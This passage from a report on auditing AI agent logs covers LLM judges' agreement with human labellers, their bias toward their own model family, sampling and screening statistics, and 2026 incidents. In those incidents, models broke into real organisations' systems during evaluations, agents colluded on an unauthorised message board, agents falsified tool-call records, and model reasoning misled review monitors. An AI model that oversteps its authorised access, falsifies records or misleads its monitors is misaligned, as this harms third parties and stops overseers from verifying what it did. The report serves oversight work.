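Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and pₑ is the rate expected if each side gave its verdicts at random while keeping its own proportion of flagged cases. The judge flagged 77% of cases and the people flagged 20%, so pₑ is 0.77 × 0.20 + 0.23 × 0.80, or about 0.34. Kappa is about 0.08, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa between the two people was 0.985.

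The judge had passed an earlier check by giving the same answer more than 90% of the time when asked again, which showed only that it was consistent. Its prompt contained the rule, the conversation and the tool results, but no rubric or examples, and the judge had to give its verdict before its reason. Mishra and colleagues didn't test whether a better prompt would have helped.

They also used this judge to help train another model to provoke violations. During one training run, the confirmation violations it reported rose from 133 to 302, but a program that checked the tool calls confirmed none of them. If a company trains its agent to satisfy the judge it uses for audits, the agent could instead learn to avoid flags without behaving better.

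### How far do people agree?

Human labels are a weaker standard when people disagree. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators decided whether chatbot replies violated a rubric. The model judge agreed with the annotators in 86.7% of cases (κ = 0.71), nearly as often as they agreed with each other (88.9%, κ = 0.76).

Experts can disagree about whether a log breaks a rule. For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts searched long transcripts for values that agents had made up. Their agreement was only 0.398 on a version of kappa for several raters, while the judge's agreement with the majority of the experts was 0.707. The experts probably had different thresholds for what counted as made up, and the majority vote evened out these differences. One reviewer's labels would therefore be a poor test of a judge for this kind of rule.

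A judge can also agree with people on most runs and still miss most violations. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), two people labelled 30 agent runs for policy violations and, after settling their disagreements, counted five. A committee of three strong models (Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) agreed with them on 24 runs, or 80%. But the committee found only one of the five violations, and a program that always answered "no violation" would have agreed with the people on 25 runs. The committee's kappa was 0.14. Five violations are too few to estimate its sensitivity precisely, but the case shows why an auditor should report sensitivity and the false positive rate separately.

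Detailed labels are even harder to assign. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared one person's labels for 56 steps from agent transcripts with those of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. Agreement (kappa) was 0.22 on whether a step involved planning and 0.14 on whether it involved reasoning.

### Do judges favour their own model family?

The judge may be lenient if it comes from the same developer as the shop's agent. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were apparently responding to the answers themselves.

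Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour models from their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that vision-language models built on Qwen mostly favoured one another. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, compared with other judges, Gemma and LLaMA judges favoured smaller models from their own family by 3.80 and 2.63 percentage points, while a Qwen judge was 2.78 points harsher on smaller Qwen models. *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong family pattern in grading replies for child safety, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found none after using human scores to adjust for differences in quality.

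Without that adjustment, a judge that prefers its own model family's answers because they are better could look biased. Studies that rank answers also don't directly measure leniency towards violations. But using a rubric doesn't guarantee fairness, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that found same-family preference in rubric grading too.

Using a judge from a different developer than the agent's is a simple precaution. On 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini in *iOSWorld* (2026), a Gemini judge agreed with people slightly better than a judge from the agent's own family did. Models from different developers may still make the same mistakes, so agreement among them can't replace human labels.

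### Text that misleads the judge

A log contains text from the agent, customers and any website the agent visited, and some of it may be addressed to whoever reviews the log. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested the effect of adding such text to incorrect answers. Judges often became more accurate, apparently because they treated the text as a sign that something was wrong. Nagarajan and colleagues inserted reassuring messages into transcripts of sabotage and found no significant change in detection. They used only 48 transcripts per message, so they could have missed a modest effect. They also didn't test agents that try to keep evidence out of a summary.

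Less obvious text can change more verdicts. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, invented citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every judge that wrote out its answers. The shop's agent might similarly cite a refund policy clause that doesn't exist, and a judge that hasn't been given the policy could accept the reply as accurate.

Nagarajan and colleagues tell the judge model to treat the rule and the record as data and ignore any instructions inside the record. An auditor can also remove a suspicious passage, rerun the judge and send the transcript to a person if the verdict changes.

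### Checking rule D

The shop should split rule D into two checks. To check accuracy, a model can list each factual statement in the agent's replies, with its entry number. A program can then compare amounts and dates with the order and payment records, and a judge can compare statements about refunds with the policy in force that day. If the agent promised that the money would arrive by Friday and the shop has no bank record, the verdict on that statement is undecidable.

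To assess courtesy, the judge needs the full transcript, because a one-line answer may look curt on its own but be polite after the customer has asked for a yes or no. At least two people should label a validation set separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and then compare their reasons. If they disagree about whether "as I already told you" is rude, the shop should settle that in the rubric before anyone tests the judge.

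The judge could then read every transcript, and people could review the ones it flags and a sample of the rest. Reviewers who carefully apply the same rubric will still disagree about some replies. The audit report should list those replies as disputed, since a one-vote majority is poor grounds for finding a violation.

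## How many records must be examined, and what does a clean result show?

If the log has the necessary fields, a program can check rules A, B and C in every session. Rule D, which requires courteous and accurate replies, takes much longer to check, so an auditor may read only a sample. Suppose the shop's agent has handled 10 million sessions, and the auditor reads 3,000 of them and finds no rude or false reply. What the auditor can conclude about the other 9,997,000 depends on how they chose the sample and how many violations they would miss when reading.

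### Random samples

If a share p of all sessions contains a violation, a randomly chosen session is compliant with probability 1 − p. The chance that n such sessions are all compliant is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of transcripts contain a violation, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. An auditor who reads 3,000 random transcripts and finds no violations can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below about 0.1%.

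To get the same bound for any sample size, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, which medical researchers use when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect.

| Clean random transcripts | Highest rate still plausible | Violations still possible in 10 million sessions |
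|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

The shop's clean sample is thus compatible with up to 10,000 violations. A sample of 3,000 transcripts has only a 3% chance of catching a fault that affects one session in 100,000. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 300,000 transcripts, which would take 25,000 hours to read at five minutes each.

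The rule assumes that the reader notices every violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a trial reports none. If a reader notices a share s of violations, the bound becomes 3/(n × s). Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used this reasoning to plan how many transcripts to check for flaws in tests of AI agents. To rule out a rate of 5% or more, they needed about 75 clean transcripts if human readers caught 80% of flaws, and about 120 if an automated scanner caught 50%. If the shop's readers also catch 80%, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, or up to 12,500 violations.

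The bound is also weaker for any smaller group of sessions. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, applies the rule separately to groups such as patients in a particular age range. If only 60 of the shop's 3,000 transcripts involve refunds above $200, the rate of rude or false replies in those sessions could be as high as 3/60, or 5%.

### Screening every session

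A language model can read all 10 million sessions. Suppose 100 of them contain violations, and the model flags 90% of those and 0.5% of the rest.

| | Violations | Compliant sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 50,000 | about 50,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 9,949,900 | about 9,949,910 |

Only about one flag in 560 is a real violation, because compliant sessions outnumber violations 100,000 to one and the false positive rate is 0.5%. People would need more than 4,000 hours to read all the flagged transcripts.

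The auditor doesn't know that the screen missed only ten violations. Suppose the auditor reads 3,000 random unflagged transcripts and finds no violations. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the 9.95 million unflagged sessions, or nearly 10,000, could still contain one. The auditor therefore can't tell from this sample whether the screen catches 90% of violations or less than 1%. To rule out ten or more missed violations, the auditor would have to read over 2.5 million unflagged transcripts.

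### Correcting for the screen's errors

If the auditor knows the screen's error rates, the number of flags can give an estimate of the number of violations. Let a be the share of sessions flagged, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Flags come from violations that the screen catches and compliant sessions that it wrongly flags:

a = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (a − f) ÷ (s − f)

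Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. For the shop, a is 0.5009%, so p is (0.005009 − 0.005) ÷ (0.9 − 0.005), or about 0.001%. That gives the correct total of 100 violations.

If the true false positive rate is 0.45%, the same flags imply a violation rate of (0.005009 − 0.0045) ÷ (0.9 − 0.0045), or about 0.057%, and the estimate rises from 100 violations to about 5,700. If the false positive rate is 0.55%, the formula gives about −5,500 violations. To measure the false positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points, the auditor would need human labels for about 76,000 compliant transcripts.

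It would take less work to read all 50,090 flagged transcripts. If people confirm 90 violations among them, the false positive rate no longer matters, and the auditor can divide 90 by the sensitivity of 90% to estimate a total of 100. An error in the sensitivity then changes the estimate much less. If the sensitivity were 45%, the estimate would be 200.

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses a language model to estimate each day what share of views goes to content that breaks its policies. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain that false positives are the main source of error when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views involve a violation and the false positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the flags are wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to reduce false positives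 while keeping sensitivity high enough.

The correction divides by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate, so it is also unreliable when the two are close, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. Mishra and colleagues' flight-booking judge had rates of 90% and 73%, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate would shift the estimate by about six points.

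The correction can't help if a screen flags nothing. The quality check in the coffee-ordering study by Zhang and colleagues flagged nothing, so the formula gives zero or less, whatever the check's sensitivity.

### Stratified and targeted samples

An auditor who can read only a limited number of transcripts can learn more from them by dividing the sessions into groups, or *strata*, and sampling some more heavily than others. Each transcript is then weighted by the number of sessions it represents. Mohl and colleagues sampled flagged and unflagged transcripts separately to measure how well their scanners worked. One scanner, which looked for leaked answers, had flagged 52 of the 62 violations that reviewers confirmed, or 84%. Each unflagged transcript in the sample generally represented more transcripts than a flagged one did, so weighting lowered the estimated sensitivity to 70%.

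The weights can make an estimate unstable. Suppose the shop's auditor reads 3,000 flagged transcripts, each representing about 17 sessions, and 3,000 unflagged ones, each representing about 3,300. If the auditor finds five violations among the flagged transcripts and none among the unflagged ones, the estimated total is about 80 violations. One violation among the unflagged transcripts would raise that estimate to about 3,400.

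Pinterest goes further and gives each item its own chance of selection, based on its number of views and a risk score. For three policy areas, this put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as selection by views alone. Dividing by each item's chance of selection then removes the bias towards risky content. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, the setting that concentrated most heavily on high scores made the margin of error almost three times as wide as a moderate setting did, because a few items had most of the weight in the estimate.

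These methods can give a rate because every session has a known chance of selection above zero. A targeted sample doesn't meet that condition. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at transcripts with tool errors, runs that nearly hit a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. The shop's auditor might read 500 sessions in which customers wrote "rude" or "manager", and find 40 violations. That is 8% of the sample, but the auditor picked those sessions because they looked bad. The rate in the other sessions is probably lower, by an unknown amount, so the auditor can report only that there were at least 40 violations.

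The auditor can read all of the most dangerous sessions. If 400 sessions involved refunds above $5,000, reading all 400 removes sampling error for that group. It doesn't provide an estimate for the other sessions, and the auditor has to know beforehand which sessions are dangerous. Readers also miss defects. Two people independently labelled 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues and disagreed about eight. In seven of those, one of them had missed a real defect.

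### Planted violations and second screens

An auditor can measure a screen's sensitivity directly by adding known violations to a copy of the log and counting how many the screen flags. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 100 confirmed violations are enough to measure a sensitivity near 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. If there is one real violation per 100,000 sessions, an auditor would have to check all 10 million sessions to find that many. Planting 200 violations takes far less time, and if the screen flags 180 of them, its sensitivity on planted cases is 90%, plus or minus about four percentage points.

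Real violations may be harder to spot than planted ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which models reviewing answer keys with planted defects caught added items six to seven times more often than omitted ones. A screen that catches every planted insult could still miss replies that leave out the deadline for returning a product. Mohl and colleagues used artificial violations to develop their scanners but excluded them from the final accuracy figures.

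A second screen offers another way to estimate what the first one missed. Suppose the first screen finds 90 real violations, the second finds 80, and 72 appear on both lists. The second screen found 72 of the first screen's 90, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all violations, the total is 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. In general,

total ≈ (number on list 1 × number on list 2) ÷ number on both

Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. It works only if the second screen is as likely to find violations that the first one missed as violations that the first one found. If both screens missed 900 politely worded falsehoods, the lists would look the same and the estimate would still be 100.

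Language models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates that a panel of nine model judges was worth only about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Using a different kind of model may not solve this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 cases that another type of model had confidently got wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance.

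A second screen catches some extra violations. Mohl and colleagues found that two models separately detected 25% and 45% of unclear answer formats, and together detected 61% when a flag from either model counted. The false positive rate also rose, to 13%.

Capture-recapture can also estimate how many actions are missing from every log. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed agent sessions on a test system while shutting down and restarting the components that forwarded its log records. The method compared those logs with a record of the system's final state. Its 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, though Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for integrity problems. When the method used only the two forwarded logs, which failed at the same time, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

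The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, but was barely wider than before. An auditor therefore has to judge from the system's design whether its records fail independently.

### Auditing as continuous measurement

A bound from one audit applies only to sessions up to that date, but the agent keeps working afterwards. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, propose treating auditing as the statistical problem of "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". A constraint is a property the system should have, such as fairness or safety. The auditor estimates the risk that the system violates the constraint, updates the estimate as evidence arrives, and calls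 for action if the risk passes a threshold.

They argue that a fixed test can't do this because users and data change, and the correct answer may become known late or never. If the shop's auditor counts promises about when refunds will arrive as accurate until someone disproves them, the latest week will always look better than it was. The auditor should instead mark those promises as undecided until the outcome is known.

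The paper is a position paper without experiments and sets no thresholds. Its approach would at least make the shop decide what rate of rude replies is too high, such as one in 1,000. The approach suits rule A less well, because a single early refund breaks that rule and no sample can prove that the rate of early refunds is exactly zero.

Statistics also can't settle which constraint to apply. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it was unfair because its false positive rates differed by race. The developer used the same data to argue that the tool met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score means the same risk for every group.

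### Checking repeatedly as logs arrive

The rule of three assumes that the auditor chose the sample size in advance. Repeated checks create more chances for a false alarm. If an auditor tests a new sample every month with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Adding each month's transcripts to a growing sample makes this chance rise more slowly, but an auditor who keeps recalculating an ordinary 95% interval will eventually get one that excludes the true rate.

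Some newer methods avoid this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses one to check labels in datasets. Suppose the shop tolerates violations of rule D in at most 1% of sessions. The auditor starts with one unit of play money and bets that the true rate is higher. After each random transcript, the auditor multiplies the money by

1 + λ × (Z − m)

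where m is the tolerated rate, Z is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and λ is a stake chosen before reading the transcript. With m = 0.01 and λ = 4, each violation multiplies the money by 4.96 and each compliant transcript multiplies it by 0.96.

If the true rate is exactly 1%, these multipliers average 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, there is then at most a one in twenty chance that the money ever reaches 20. The auditor can therefore check after every transcript and stop as soon as the money reaches 20. For example, if the 40th transcript is the third violation, the money jumps from about 5 to about 27, which is strong evidence that the rate is above 1%.

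The auditor can also bet that the rate is below 1% by changing the plus sign in the formula to a minus. With the largest allowed stake, the money reaches 20 after about 300 clean transcripts, the same number as under the rule of three, but a single violation reduces the money to zero permanently. With a stake of 0.5, reaching 20 takes about 600 clean transcripts, but a violation only roughly halves the money.

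Repeated checking can also work when people read only some of the transcripts a model has labelled. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), people first check a fixed share of cases, and the method then uses their answers to adjust each later case's chance of human review. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) shows that selective checking can remain valid if the auditor knows each case's chance of human review. The auditor must not decide whether to include a transcript after seeing the human verdict.

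### When the model or its users change

Suppose the auditor reads 3,000 transcripts spread evenly over a month and finds no violations, but the shop switched to a new model for the last three days. Only about 300 of the transcripts come from the new model, so its violation rate could be as high as 1%, ten times the bound for the whole month. The auditor should therefore report the results for each version separately.

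A long clean record can also hide a change for the worse. An auditor who starts with one unit and bets at λ = 4 that the rate is above 1% will have almost nothing left after 500 compliant transcripts. If a new model then starts insulting customers, the auditor would need to see 15 violations in a row for the money to reach 20 units. The auditor should start a new bet with each version, though each bet carries its own chance of a false alarm.

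If the shop buys access to its model from another company, it may not know that the model has changed. *SLICE* (2026) describes a way to estimate what share of queries a provider passes to a different model. The auditor repeatedly asks for random choices, such as a random number, because models differ in how often they give each answer. The test used real replies from two models but simulated the switching between them.

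A new model can also change the screen's error rates. If the new agent writes more bluntly, the screen may wrongly flag more of its replies, and a change of 0.05 percentage points is enough to move the shop's estimate by thousands. Reusing the old error rates assumes they haven't changed. Pinterest has people check a random part of each day's sample. When its estimate jumps, it relabels the same items and has experts check the flagged items that most affect the result.

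Even if neither the agent nor the screen changes, the rate can rise because customers ask for different things. Suppose the agent is rude in 2% of sessions about complaints and 0.1% of others. If complaints grow from 5% to 20% of sessions after Christmas, the overall rate rises from about 0.2% to about 0.5%. Separate rates for each type of session would show that the agent's behaviour hasn't changed, although more customers are getting rude replies.

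## What have large retrospective reviews found, and who was able to check them?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI searched far more records than the shop's 10 million sessions, looking for cases where their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The records came from evaluation and training runs rather than customers' sessions, so they are poor evidence of how often deployed models do this. The searches are more useful as evidence of how well a company can find serious violations in its own logs and how much an outsider can check.

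### Anthropic's searches

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that these were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but in some exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular, a misconfiguration had given it access.

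Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, had led to unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the six had attacked the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.
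- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

None of the prompts stated which systems the model could attack. The access was unauthorised because the owners hadn't agreed to it, but an auditor who checked the transcripts only against the written instructions might have found no violation.

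Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting its review, and sent notices to the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest attacks dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected anything.

In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that it had relied on an AI agent for the search, partly to disclose the incidents quickly. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling records for METR, which evaluates AI models. The transcripts recorded a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems.

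The search had left out the relevant transcripts, so measuring its sensitivity on the 141,006 runs would not have revealed the problem. An auditor needs a separate list of every run, perhaps from billing or scheduling records, to check that the search covered them all. The fourth incident was about seven months old when Anthropic found it. If Anthropic had kept transcripts for only six months, the minimum in the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems, it might already have deleted the transcripts of that incident.

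Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, many from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and some from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models practise tasks for rewards. An initial screen flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

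Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the search's sensitivity. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four one time in 16. All four came from the same partner's exercises, so other kinds of incident might have been harder to spot. Because Anthropic reported on cases "of similar or worse severity", the result doesn't rule out milder ones.

### Reasoning that misled the reader

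Anthropic also tested whether its routine delayed review would have flagged the first three incidents. The review used Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts and a second filter to check Opus's flags. On the Mythos 5 transcript, the review flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, too few to have raised an alarm. Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and Opus accepted this description. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the review flagged about 50% of the actions.

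Removing the reasoning isn't always an improvement. Anthropic's review would have flagged the research model's transcript, but probably only because that model wrote about the harm it had caused. An auditor could run the check with and without the reasoning, and have a person read any transcript that either version flags. This doubles the number of checks and produces more false alarms, which seems acceptable when the violations are this serious.

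The same reasoning had misled Anthropic's staff. In their July report, they judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than failures of alignment (getting models to behave as intended), because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in the later assessment and acknowledged that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

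To get better evidence, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, after editing the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the model's behaviour to biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing) and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

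An outsider with only the transcript couldn't have run this experiment, because it requires access to the model. The basic account of who had accessed what mostly held up on the second look. However, on 10 September Anthropic corrected a statement that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems, because it had tried to get into several but succeeded with only one.

### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

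After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began searching its earlier training and evaluation runs for other organisations that its models had affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that it involved 50 petabytes of data and cost $500,000 a day, and that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations. These figures don't show what share of the affected organisations the search found.

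In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways in June, and apologised for its response. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) gives OpenAI's account of the most serious case, which involved statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. An experimental model had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

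The access took place on 18 June in the United States, which was already 19 June in Australia. The table uses Australian dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
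| 11 September | Services Australia staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

A better search might have shortened the first 54 days, but not the next 29, because OpenAI had already found the incident by then. During those 29 days, Services Australia didn't know about the weakness and so couldn't fix it. When notice is late, logs may also be deleted before anyone knows to keep them. If the agency had kept its server logs for only 60 days, it would have had no record of its own to compare with OpenAI's.

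OpenAI's review also covered three other Australian sites. In one case, OpenAI's agents had found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics from a Victorian health agency. According to Gibson, OpenAI considered it unclear how much of this information should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's policies. An auditor could see what the agents retrieved from OpenAI's log, but would need those policies to decide whether the agents had broken a rule.

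### Was it a hack?

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the Medicare incident a "hack" on 24 September and said that the model had written files to an internal server. OpenAI's public account at the time mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) argued that the word "hack" didn't distinguish between two possibilities. The portal was a public service that accepted requests without a login, so the model might have used it as intended or gone beyond what the service was meant to expose. Outsiders couldn't tell which had happened because neither the model's transcript nor the server's logs had been published.

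Four days later OpenAI conceded that its model had gained non-public access and written files. This admission largely supported Albanese, but the public still had to rely on the two sides' statements rather than the records.

Documents released in the Australian parliament in November showed that OpenAI had told the agency more than it had told the public. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI explained that the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and had created a small test file. According to Information Age, OpenAI also reported in the email that it had no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but its statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Only someone with the transcript could tell whether OpenAI found more evidence in those 18 days or the email was wrong from the start.

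OpenAI executive Jason Kwon appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, when the company conceded that it had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Unlike readers of a company's blog, Parliament could question OpenAI in public and obtain documents that the company hadn't chosen to release.

A company can also find an incident and not publish it, so a published list includes at most the incidents that the company found and decided to release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose an incident earlier that year in which a group of its agents took over a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured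 anyone.

### An outside investigation at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident received more outside scrutiny than the Australian one. A technical report by OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. It then let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

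The runs were evaluations on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the message board and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' full written reasoning. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, but couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run that model either.

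The way OpenAI selected transcripts affected what the investigators could conclude. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They couldn't use that sample to estimate what share of agents had joined in. For the third visit, OpenAI added transcripts from every agent that a simple search linked to the message board. The investigators could then estimate that more than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack had joined it. They revised their report substantially after each return visit.

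They also checked the records for gaps by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They could read a bit over 90% of the activity, because some transcripts had pieces missing. This check is like comparing the shop's log with its payment provider's list, except that both records came from OpenAI.

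Agents had falsified some of the recorded tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but they couldn't rule out subtler changes. OpenAI attested that it hadn't redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had.

### Using a suspect as a reader

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take a person about 65,000 hours to read. The investigators used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and spent roughly $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could by hand.

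Wijk and colleagues report that the analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so the anecdotes they selected may make the attackers' reasoning look better than it was. Anthropic's delayed review of the Mythos 5 transcript failed in a similar way.

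GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. Having another developer's model read a sample of the transcripts would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let confidential data leave its systems or allow a competitor's model onto them.

These weaknesses matter less for counts of messages, which a program can check, than for claims about why hundreds of agents joined the attack.

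### What the investigators could ask and publish

OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. The parties agreed on seven questions, covering matters such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and cooperation. OpenAI had asked for the question about whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. The scope excluded earlier message boards used during training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

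According to The Decoder, METR had argued that independent researchers should also examine whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that this broader inquiry could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators took no payment and kept the right to state at the top of the report whether the removals mattered. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text noted it. One noted removal concerned how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

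Some readers accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. One wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board after a plane crash, with legislation to force companies to accept it if necessary. Wijk and colleagues, however, thanked OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts at a busy time and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

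Both sides have a point. The investigators had enough access to the evidence to correct their own early mistakes, and few outside auditors of AI systems have had comparable access. But OpenAI chose the period they could examine, and the report contains no independent assessment of whether the company's safeguards are now adequate.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

In the table, Anthropic's agreement with METR appears to give outsiders more freedom. The left column describes an investigation that took place, and the right describes what Anthropic said it would allow.

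| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, as set by OpenAI | Can extend beyond the dates of the incidents |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, selected by OpenAI | Wide-ranging access, including transcripts from outside the incidents |
| Staff | Interviews with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Time | Six days, over three visits | Eight weeks, with extensions by mutual agreement |

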